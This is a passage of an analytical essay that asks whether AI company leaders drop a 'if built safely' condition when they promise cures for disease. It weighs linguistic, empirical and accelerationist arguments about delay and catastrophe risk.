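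Pérez-Urbina then coded the texts sentence by sentence. Twelve codes marked expressions of trust in technology, each with an opposite code for sentences that contradict it, and ten more marked ways of responding to concerns about AI. Pérez-Urbina counted codes per thousand words to compare long and short texts, and the most important codes got double weight. In the paper's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (three per thousand words, double weight) and four that overvalue efficiency (two per thousand words, single weight). Those sentences contribute (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points. A text's overall score is its points for trust in technology minus its points against.

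The two most common beliefs were that technology will create a better, even utopian, world and that technology drives progress. They appeared together in ten of the 14 texts. In 13 of the 14, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed more technology as the remedy. The exception was Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which acknowledges no risks.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The 13 texts include Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, which Pérez-Urbina scores as among the most critical in the collection. Anyone who describes a danger and then proposes a technical safeguard fits the pattern, including an engineer trying to meet the safety condition.

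The first figure is more relevant to the missing condition, but Pérez-Urbina had no code for conditions. One of the paper's examples, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", gets both of the common codes. If an author began that sentence with "if we govern it well", a coder might also count it as a challenge to inevitability, but would have no way to record that the promise was now conditional. The promises in the ten texts could therefore be mostly unconditional or mostly conditional.

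The choice of texts probably favours the speakers. Pérez-Urbina left out anything under 750 words and nearly all speech, which excludes posts on X and television interviews, where speakers are most likely to omit a condition. Hassabis isn't in the collection because he had published nothing that qualified.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes, in passages of roughly three lines, and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values.

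Leach reports that ten of 16 participants came from industry, but also that 21 people testified, which matches the list in the paper's appendix. Leach labels eight of the 21 simply as technology industry. Another five have a mixed or former connection to it, including Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies. Industry was well represented, but how far it dominated depends on who counts as industry.

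Leach found that senators often dropped the qualifications from what witnesses had told them. Altman testified that OpenAI was working on tools that "one day" could help with problems such as curing cancer, and added that its current systems couldn't do this. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach's other example is weaker because Senator Dick Durbin kept the hedge, speaking of "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do.

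Blumenthal's remark, like NIK's caption in November, is a real case of a promise becoming stronger when someone else repeats it. But Blumenthal, not Altman, dropped the qualification, which was about what AI could do at the time, not about safety. Leach coded themes and didn't record which promises came with conditions, so the study can't show how often witnesses stated the safety condition or whether they saved it for hostile questions.

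Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett read them closely, without coding or counting, and found four moves in both:

- The author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies.
- The author presents powerful AI as the next stage of human history.
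- The author admits risks without letting them change the optimistic conclusion.
- The author describes a future that cannot arrive without companies like the author's own.

Admitting risks in this way bears on the safety condition. Altman gives the risks of AI in general one sentence, in which he writes that the "upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle those risks. He makes safety a duty there, but doesn't say that the prosperity depends on it. Amodei discusses obstacles at length, and opens by explaining that he had avoided talking about benefits partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. Barkett attributes this to the pressure of Amodei's position, not to bad faith.

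Barkett proposes testing such passages by asking whether an admission narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives, or still matters by the end of the essay, and finds that Amodei's opening does none of these. The test is useful for hedges but can miss conditions, because a condition can limit the futures a forecast applies to without making the forecast less bold. Amodei's phrase "if everything goes right" is such a condition. Barkett didn't record which forecasts it covers, so the comparison can't show that the forecasts were unconditional.

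Pérez-Urbina also analysed *Machines of Loving Grace* and judged it more favourably, classing it as "benign techno-optimism", in which the author tempers high hopes by denying that progress is inevitable and by proposing non-technological remedies. Barkett gives the concessions in the same essay almost no weight. Because two careful readers can disagree this much about one text, a count of "conditional" promises would mean little unless the researcher had defined in advance what counts as a condition.

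### Whether anyone has documented the retreat

To show slippage, a critic would have to follow a single speaker from an unconditional promise through a challenge to a retreat, and none of these researchers does. The writers in Pérez-Urbina's collection raised the risks themselves, and so did Amodei in the opening that Barkett criticises. Altman qualified his promise as he made it, before any senator had objected. The examples that LaCroix and colleagues discuss show that a speaker could retreat, but they don't show anyone doing so.

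The journalism has the same gap. Huffington quotes confident promises and people who disagree with them, and the medical replies Marcus collected in November also attack a confident promise.

None of this clears the speakers, because none of these researchers were looking for a retreat. A study looking for one would collect everything a given executive had said about cures, including posts, interviews and testimony, and record whether each statement included the safety condition and whether someone had just raised an objection. If the condition appeared in 80% of the answers to objections and 10% of the unprompted promises, that would support the critics, though not conclusively, since people asked about danger naturally talk about danger. It would be stronger evidence if the same people repeatedly returned to unconditional promises afterwards.

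Critics can also make the complaint without showing that an executive later retreats to the conditional claim. By the standard that LaCroix and colleagues apply to words, leaving out the condition is already a fault if the executive can foresee that the public will take "AI will cure cancer" as unconditional. Amodei's August post partly supports the critics, because it shows a chief executive aware that most people find the line deceptive. But it also suggests that most people don't believe the line, and a promise people don't believe is unlikely to mislead them in the way the critics describe. Experiments on listeners would be needed to tell which effect is larger, and the three studies of language contain none.

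### Why some critics reject the condition itself

Other critics would still object if every executive said "if we build it safely" every time, because they think the condition directs attention to catastrophe and away from more likely ways the promise could fail.

One criticism is that the technology doesn't deliver. In August 2026 the technology news site The Information reported on this under the headline *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. One of the scientists was Eric Topol, who considers himself a Hassabis "superfan". Huffington quotes him as saying in the interview that medicine has no cures for diabetes, Alzheimer's or heart disease, and that there is "no precedent" for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years. He also complained that such talk "sets the expectations for AI too high".

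The AI leaders' main argument is that powerful AI would break with precedent, so a lack of precedent doesn't show that they are wrong. But it does mean they should explain to their listeners how AI would do this, and the phrase "if built safely" doesn't explain it.

The target may also be badly defined. Huffington quotes Catherine Young of Harvard, who says that cancer is more than 200 distinct diseases and that scientists who study it rarely talk about "curing cancer". Huffington's own objection is that an estimated 80% of chronic disease and premature death is due to how people eat, sleep, move and cope with stress. If that is roughly right, even a perfectly safe AI that discovered excellent drugs would leave much of the problem unsolved.

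The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all other arguments". Because AGI has no settled definition, the institute argues, its promoters can promise that it will solve almost anything. The problems they name are so large that any present harm or expense looks small next to the benefit of solving them. Building AGI then takes priority over other ways of solving those problems, and eventually over other goals.

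The institute's main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about the emissions of AI data centres. He argued that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let AI solve the problem. The institute replies that this hides the fact that any real solution needs political will, international cooperation and practical help for displaced people. Adding "if AGI is built safely" wouldn't affect Schmidt's argument, so the institute's complaint is different from the one about a missing condition.

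A figure from the Senate hearings shows why conditions do so little to weaken this kind of argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified that if researchers build AGI, its cash value could be at least $14 quadrillion. Even a 1% chance of that is worth $140 trillion on paper, more than the world economy produces in a year. If a condition cuts the probability a hundredfold, the expected gain still outweighs any ordinary objection. The result changes only when the calculation also includes the harm from failure. Russell evidently considered that harm, since he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Leach treats the figure as an example of inflated promises, but Russell described the money as a magnet "pulling us forward", which sounds at least as much like a warning about incentives.

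AI Now also argues that warnings of catastrophe help the companies, because they advertise AI as immensely powerful. The institute quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, in which the company wrote that it is hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine the damage "if built or used incorrectly". On this view, the safety condition is part of the sales pitch. But a warning can be good publicity and also be true, so to dismiss the warnings, the institute needs separate grounds for thinking that AI won't become so powerful. It relied partly on a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey now offers much less support.

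In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object to the choice implied by the condition "if built safely". In the story they describe, either developers give AGI the right values and it brings limitless abundance, or they fail and it wipes people out. Someone who states the condition has accepted that story and hopes for the first ending. They think a more ordinary outcome deserves attention, in which a vaguely defined technology attracts enormous private and public spending while its promoters avoid accountability. They advise listeners to ask which social or political problems a speaker wants to paper over.

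The objection about who gains from AI becomes more serious if the technology works. Leach notes that participants in the hearings mostly treated AI's benefits as a good for everyone, without asking whether a small group might collect most of them. Barkett makes a related point about power. In both essays, the sick and poor of the developing world are the most prominent beneficiaries, but they have no say in which risks are acceptable or what the companies should build. A safe AI could produce a cancer drug that only rich countries can afford, and the conditional promise would still be true as worded.

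Conditions can also make a promise harder to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can verify them in the present. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that an undated promise with a safety condition can go unrefuted indefinitely. Amodei's forecast for cancer has faults, but people will be able to check it by the end of 2036.

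The two complaints call for different remedies. A speaker who always adds "if we build it safely" has answered the critics who want the condition stated, but Hanna and Bender would say that the speaker is still telling the myth. Javorsky's position suggests what might satisfy more of the critics. According to the Center for Humane Technology, which produces the podcast, Javorsky believes AI can be revolutionary for medicine "if we build it the right way". That condition alone is as vague as Amodei's "if we do this right", but Javorsky also argues that a race to superintelligence won't lead to a cure. This gives the condition some content, because an outsider can look at what a company is building and how it spends its money long before anyone knows whether the cures will come.

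## The speakers' case that the condition is stated or understood

When critics accuse AI executives of leaving out the safety condition, the executives can answer that they have already published it, at length and under their own names. On this view, someone who has warned about AI for years shouldn't have to repeat the warning every time they mention a benefit such as curing cancer.

### Where the speakers wrote it down

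The best evidence for the defence is *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay explaining the reasoning behind his medical forecasts. In the second paragraph he introduces his subject as a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right", and he repeats the phrase near the end. He also reminds readers of the condition twice in passing. He writes that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything", and when he mentions an AI that isn't aligned with human aims, he doesn't pursue the case because "we're back to talking about risks".

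Amodei also addresses capability, approval and access, the other three things a cure depends on. His timetable starts only when someone has built "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to direct laboratory work and run as millions of copies. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

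On approval, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. When something works very well, regulators can move faster, as they did when they approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months. He is less confident about access. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and says that success "is not guaranteed".

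A reader who finishes the essay therefore knows far more about what a cure depends on than "if built safely" could convey. But few people who hear the forecast will have read the essay. The prediction that medicine could eliminate most cancer comes several thousand words after the first "if everything goes right". Amodei also leaves the condition out when he summarizes the biology, writing that AI "will allow us to compress" decades of progress into a few years, so anyone who quotes only that summary omits it too.

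Amodei has been consistent about how to read the essay. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a companion essay about AI's dangers, describes the earlier essay as the dream of a civilization "where the risks had been addressed". He published the companion in January, ten months before doctors attacked the roadshow forecast, so he didn't invent this reading to answer them.

He also gave four reasons in 2024 for having said so little about benefits:

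- Market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks, so talking about risks does more good.
- AI companies that talk up the benefits can sound like propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from the dangers.
- Leaders who describe the world after powerful AI can start to sound like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- Talk of radical futures tends to come with science-fiction trappings that make people take it less seriously.

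The first reason supports the defence, because an audience that has mostly heard a speaker discuss danger may well remember the danger when he talks about cures. The second is harder to reconcile with the events of 2026. Amodei wrote that it's "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for promoting what you own, and a video for prospective shareholders is a clear case of that.

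Altman leaves more for the reader to infer in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. In the fourth paragraph, he promises that the gains to quality of life "will be enormous". Eighteen paragraphs later, he writes that "we do need to solve the safety issues", and suggests solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Before that, the closest he comes to a condition on the benefits is the parenthesis "(and good governance)" in a sentence about what abundant intelligence and energy could bring. He never explicitly makes the promise conditional on safety. A careful reader can infer the condition from the order of his two steps, but another reader could take safety as one item on a long list of things to do.

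Hassabis mostly speaks in interviews and keynotes, where reporters decide which of his statements appear together. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, the written version of his 2025 *60 Minutes* interview, reports that he believes the end of disease "could be within reach in the next decade". Three paragraphs later, it says he "also feels AI needs guardrails". The word "also" presents the need for guardrails as a separate opinion, but CBS chose that word, so it is poor evidence of how Hassabis himself connects the two.

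Hassabis's statements in 2026 vary. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the next decade might bring a technological shakeout but that he remained convinced of the destination, and quoted his company's mission of solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". In May, near the end of the keynote at Google's annual developer conference, he said the company hoped to reinvent drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease", a line that Song, in *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?*, singled out for its deadpan delivery. Good Morning America's *Google DeepMind CEO says AI could unlock breakthroughs in medicine* paraphrased him as telling an interviewer the same week that AI is a catalyst for global solutions as long as the world is ready to adapt and govern it. In August, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he told employees that AI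 should prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer", a phrase quoted in the blog post *Cure all disease* (2026).

Two of these are goals, not forecasts. People can aim at something they think unlikely, so they can honestly state a goal without an "if", and it is unfair to list "the goal of one day solving all disease" among the promises that lack a condition. The February remarks are closer to a forecast, and it is hard to find a condition in them.

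By September 2026 Amodei was putting the condition much closer to the claim about benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI "could cure most major diseases" in five to ten years, and three sentences later that it can be the latest of many technological miracles if "carefully wielded". His next paragraph is about risks.

| Statement | Promise | Condition | How far apart |
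|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 essay | Elimination of most cancer | "If everything goes right" | Several thousand words |
| Altman, 2025 essay | Gains that "will be enormous" | Solve safety and alignment | Eighteen paragraphs |
| Hassabis, 2025, as CBS News reported it | End of disease possibly within reach in a decade | Guardrails, not tied to the promise | Three paragraphs |
| Hassabis, May 2026 interview, as Good Morning America reported it | AI as a catalyst for global solutions | The world must adapt and govern it | Same sentence |
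| Amodei, September 2026 essay | AI could cure most major diseases | "Carefully wielded" | Three sentences |

Speakers can state the condition right next to the claim. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future and qualified the claim in six words, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, set a stronger condition in a comment beneath the statement. He wrote that the benefits will be enormous, "from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos", and that people can capture them while managing the risks "but only if" they build the tools for slowing development in time.

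So the record shows that these speakers don't hide the condition, though critics can still argue that it is missing from the places where most people encounter the promise.

### How "will" can carry an unspoken condition

Another defence is that speakers don't need to state the condition because listeners already understand it. Someone who says "The train will arrive at six" doesn't mean that it will arrive at six even if a landslide blocks the line. If a landslide does block the line and the speaker says "I meant if nothing went badly wrong", nobody accuses them of retreating to a safer claim, because they meant that from the start and everyone knew it.

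The linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of conditionals explains how this can happen. Kratzer treats statements with words such as "must" and "can" as claims about a range of possible situations, and linguists often treat statements with "will" the same way. Context limits the range to the situations that fit the relevant facts and, among those, to the ones that come closest to some standard, such as the normal course of events. "The train will arrive at six" is true if it arrives at six in every situation that remains.

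On this account, the job of an "if" clause is to narrow the range further. Call the range of futures under discussion D:

- "B will happen" is true if B happens in every future in D.
- "If A, B will happen" is true if B happens in every future in D where A holds.

If the conversation has already limited D to futures where A holds, the two sentences make the same claim. Among people who have agreed to discuss a world with safe AI, "AI will cure cancer" means the same as "if AI is built safely, it will cure cancer." Someone who reads *Machines of Loving Grace* from the beginning is in roughly that position.

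The restriction works only if speaker and audience both assume it and each can count on the other to do so. Suppose a station manager knows there is a one-in-four chance that the drivers will strike tomorrow, and tells a passenger who hasn't heard about it that the train will arrive at six. The manager may be thinking "if there's no strike", but the passenger doesn't know to add that condition and can justifiably be angry if the train doesn't come. One in four is also the upper end of the range Amodei has given for the chance of catastrophe, and people don't ignore a risk that large when they make plans.

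It may not be enough for listeners to agree that some condition applies, because they can supply different ones. When an executive says "AI will cure cancer", an investor in drug companies may silently add "if the trials succeed", a hospital manager "if we can afford it" and a safety researcher "if we keep control of it". Each thinks they have understood the speaker. Once somebody has asked whether AI will be safe, the speaker can no longer leave that condition unstated, just as the station manager can't leave out the strike after the passenger asks about it.

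The defence is therefore good for remarks at a workshop of AI researchers but poor for a clip on X. The theory doesn't settle how many ordinary listeners supply the condition unprompted, so experiments would have to measure it.

Another everyday use of "will" might help the speakers. A builder who says "The roof will be on by winter" is partly predicting and partly committing to make it happen. Amodei (2026) leans towards this way of thinking in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster and argues that people can make the risks very small "with the right choices". If the speaker means to bring about safety, treating it as an outside condition can seem almost defeatist.

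But no company controls the whole industry the way a builder controls a roof. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, Anthropic can't meet the safety condition through its own good conduct, so "will" can't be its promise to do so.

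### Hope and the treehouse

Amodei gives practical reasons for describing the benefits vividly. "Fear is one kind of motivator", he writes in the 2024 essay, but people need hope and something to fight for as well. He also thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than "a highly hedged and abstract one", which is a fair reason not to attach a caveat to every sentence.

The economist Paul Romer distinguishes between complacent and conditional optimism. Complacent optimism is the feeling of a child waiting for presents. Conditional optimism is the feeling of a child who wants a treehouse and thinks that with some wood, some nails and a few friends to help, the result could be wonderful. Both children are hopeful, but only the second has a reason to act.

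This is a reason to talk about cures, but it doesn't justify dropping the "if". If safety makes a cure more likely, as in the earlier invented example, that is a strong reason to work on safety. A listener who believes the cure will come anyway doesn't see that reason, and is left waiting like the child expecting presents.

Smith makes the opposite objection, that the public already hears too much about danger. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, March 2026) compares the AI companies to a door-to-door seller of a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks perfectly, leaves the whole family unable to work, and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. The percentages come from Altman and Amodei. When critics object that the companies mention the risk too much, it is hard to accuse the companies of concealing it.

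Smith doesn't want the companies to stop talking about safety, though. He considers the warning about extinction the less foolish half of their pitch, and is harshest about the claim that AI will make people economically useless. He restates the safety message as a gentler, conditional promise that the company's version of the product is less likely to kill you and that, with regulation, "the danger can be minimized".

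Smith's diagnosis also weakens the argument from context. He thinks the public won't believe that superintelligence might kill everyone until it happens. Everyone has seen *The Terminator*, he writes, and nobody thinks it's real. He advises companies to talk about terrorists making viruses, since people already fear terrorism. If he's right, most listeners have heard of the catastrophe but don't consider it a real possibility, so they are unlikely to fill in "unless that happens" when an executive promises a cure.

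### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after the roadshow video, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

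Defenders see this as evidence that Anthropic is sincere about the condition. They argue that a company that only talked about safety would have no reason to give up time for it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on the wider world looks much smaller. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he and his colleagues suspect this is slightly too low. That is about one day gained for every two to three weeks of delay. The company's other research continues during a pause in pretraining, so the work that leads to more capable systems hardly slows.

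Anthropic's second commitment may do more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this commitment through a period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

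Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about those 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's original call for a slowdown to braking to 50 km/h. He now thinks braking to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. Two or three days is the relevant figure for judging how much safer the world has become. Anthropic's sincerity depends on how much the company gives up, which can be a lot even if the delay barely changes when dangerous systems arrive. It is also uncertain how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the interval on later stages of training, as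 it might have done anyway. The transfer of more than 100 people is harder to explain that way.

Amodei makes a larger commitment in the same essay, saying that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This would show real respect for the condition, but the wording sets a very low bar for continuing, since Anthropic could carry on even if it thought safety was possible but unlikely.

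Sincerity also answers only part of the complaint. A driver who has the brakes checked every week takes the danger seriously, but that doesn't inform passengers who have never heard about the brakes. The announcement did at least put safety in the news. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) brought it to readers who would never open a long essay, although they couldn't learn from a headline about guardrails that a cure for cancer depends on them.

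### How far the motte-and-bailey charge reaches

The speakers can also dispute the accusation itself by arguing that the bold claim and the careful one may come from different people. Shackel replies that people who openly adhere to the same doctrine share responsibility for it.

A better objection is that critics pick the weakest version of what someone said. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes the central thesis of Altman's essay as seeming to be "that AI is all upside". This is unfair, because Altman also predicts in the essay that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, and he puts solving alignment ahead of spreading superintelligence. A fair but lesser criticism is that he never explicitly makes the upside depend on alignment.

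This objection is a good answer to a critic who picks one loose sentence out of a long and careful essay, but a poor one if the speaker put that sentence in front of their largest audience, because the speaker chose which version most people would hear.

A speaker can also reasonably hold a modest claim firmly and a bolder one more loosely, as most scientists do with their own theories. Someone who returns to the bolder claim with new arguments is defending it. Shackel considers the diagnosis of a motte and bailey fatal to a doctrine, but it can be fatal only when people return to the bold claim without having defended it. Amodei's 2024 argument about the pace of discovery is a direct defence of the bold medical claim, whatever its merits, and a speaker who can offer such a defence has less need to retreat to the modest claim.

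The last objection is that executives don't write the headlines. Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) reports on Hassabis's *60 Minutes* interview, in which he said "maybe within the next decade or so". The headline drops the "maybe", though the article's opening sentence restores the uncertainty with "potentially" and "possibly". Hassabis isn't to blame for the headline, but he is responsible for the missing safety condition, because his own sentence didn't include one.

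This defense does not apply when speakers publish on their own websites. Amodei chose the "could" in the subtitle of his 2024 essay, *How AI Could Transform the World for the Better*. Altman was equally free to choose his wording when he titled an essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

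## The accelerationist case that delay is what costs lives

Amodei and Altman accept that AI could go badly wrong, so critics can ask why they leave that risk out of a promise. This objection doesn't apply to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and mostly don't expect a catastrophe. When they promise that AI will save lives, they leave out the safety condition because they reject it. They may be wrong to reject it, but leaving it out isn't slippage.

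### Andreessen and "if we let it"

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is the founding statement of this view. Andreessen co-founded a16z, the venture capital firm that published it. He describes developing and spreading AI as a "moral obligation" and the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a "category error". He argues that animals have motives because evolution bred them to fight for survival. AI, in his view, is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster will.

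The weak step in the argument is from "not alive" to "no goals". A chess program isn't alive either, but it reliably finds moves that beat its opponent. People who worry about losing control of AI have in mind a system that pursues an outcome in the real world just as effectively, and their worry doesn't depend on whether evolution produced it.

Andreessen takes up five common fears about AI and rejects four, but he agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. His remedies are to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence. He thinks the greatest risk is that China gets ahead. The safety condition covers catastrophic misuse as well as loss of control, so he rejects only part of it outright. He treats faster development as the safeguard against misuse, because it would give defenders better AI.

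His promise is also conditional, since he writes that AI will improve very quickly "if we let it". He used the phrase again that October in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in a sentence about saving lives quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Unlike the safety condition, which is mainly a demand on the people who build AI, "if we let it" is a demand on everyone who might restrain them.

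The condition is also hard to check. It is easy to find out whether a government has banned large training runs, but Andreessen also names health care as one of the sectors where government intervention keeps new technology out, so a promoter could blame a missing cure on the rules for clinical trials, or on almost any other rule. The condition becomes testable only if the speaker says in advance which rules must be removed. Even then, it covers only whether AI is permitted, and a permitted AI might still not be good enough at biology to find the cure.

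A smaller gap separates the essay's title from its opening lines. Andreessen writes in the title that AI "will" save the world, and a few lines later that it "may".

### Officials, investors and campaign groups

US Vice President JD Vance has since used similar language. He told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as Nover (2025) reports in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", a line that heads The Spectator's transcript of the speech.

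That October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of the "beginning of the end" of cancer as a death sentence. Ideker, a researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the line was "inspiring, but it needs unpacking". He expected doctors to be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. Patients whose tumours resist every existing treatment would need new drugs, and he bet that designing them would take longer.

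Other officials attack the people who warn about AI. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed in November 2025 that money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he cited as evidence polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This is thin evidence, since the two countries differ in many ways besides one foundation's spending. In September 2026, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported President Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

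Investors have funded the cause. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise money to influence elections), started in August 2025 with $100 million. In its launch statement, quoted in Fortune (2025), the group said it would oppose policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". The main committee raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), all of it came from a16z, Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz. The network's backers also include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which states in its principles that humans should stay in control of AI.

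Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend $140 million on the 2026 midterm elections and hoped everyday use of AI would counter "AI-doomer" sentiment. But voters may not have heard much of the argument. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from the network that praised a candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI.

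Few of these successors repeat Andreessen's argument that AI cannot turn on people. Vance changed the subject to opportunity, and Sacks questioned who had paid for the warnings. A speaker who drops the safety condition as unnecessary should explain why it is unnecessary, and neither of these responses does so.

### The argument from benefits to speed

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

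1. AI will save many lives every year once it is good enough.
2. Each year of delay forfeits a year's worth of those lives.
3. Nothing that people gain by waiting is worth that many lives.
4. So delay is wrong.

Andreessen stated the conclusion in its strongest form in the manifesto, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that failing to prevent those deaths is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris, who rejects the argument, says accelerationists speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress might have saved. People who die because a cure came late don't know it, and nobody counts them as victims of caution. Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, admits the promise is potent. The accelerationists are right that such deaths are real and easy to overlook.

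The second step depends on what people are delaying. A journalist who reviewed the manifesto for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slowing AI in science and medicine. A government could limit the largest general-purpose models and leave specialized medical tools alone. A year's delay would then lose much less than a year's cures. By 2026 Andreessen could give a better reply, because Amodei was asking companies to slow the same general models that he expects to cure most major diseases.

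The missing "if" matters in the third step. If AI will save lives whatever anyone does about safety, then waiting gains nothing and more people die, so AI should be built quickly. But if AI will save lives *if people build it safely*, there is reason to make that condition true by hiring safety researchers, testing systems or securing them against theft. This conditional claim supports delay only as far as delay helps with that, so it gives no reason to wait another year if nobody would learn anything about safety in that time.

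Amodei cites the same benefits but concludes that companies must slow down. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". But he thinks the risks are serious and that work on them needs time to catch up.

Calling delay "murder" doesn't help Andreessen answer the Fortune reviewer, who also asked about the lives that AI could end. If holding back a cure is murder, then rushing out a system that kills people is culpable too, and the question becomes which choice would kill more.

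### How much safety a year has to buy

A simple sum gives a first answer. Suppose that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay costs 60 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost the 8 billion people now alive. The delay breaks even when it cuts the chance of that catastrophe by

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

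If a year of safety work lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%, the work saves 80 million lives on average, and the delay is worthwhile. If the chance falls only to 9.5%, the work saves 40 million lives on average, which is fewer than the delay loses.

The death figures are about right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which comes to 62 million a year. Harris puts deaths from cancer at almost 10 million a year.

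| What AI would do if it doesn't kill everyone | Lives a year's delay costs, on average | Cut in risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths, at 62 million a year | 62 million | 0.78 |
| Prevent all deaths, at 60 million a year | 60 million | 0.75 |
| Have an even chance of preventing all deaths | 30 million | 0.38 |
| Prevent all cancer deaths | 10 million | 0.13 |
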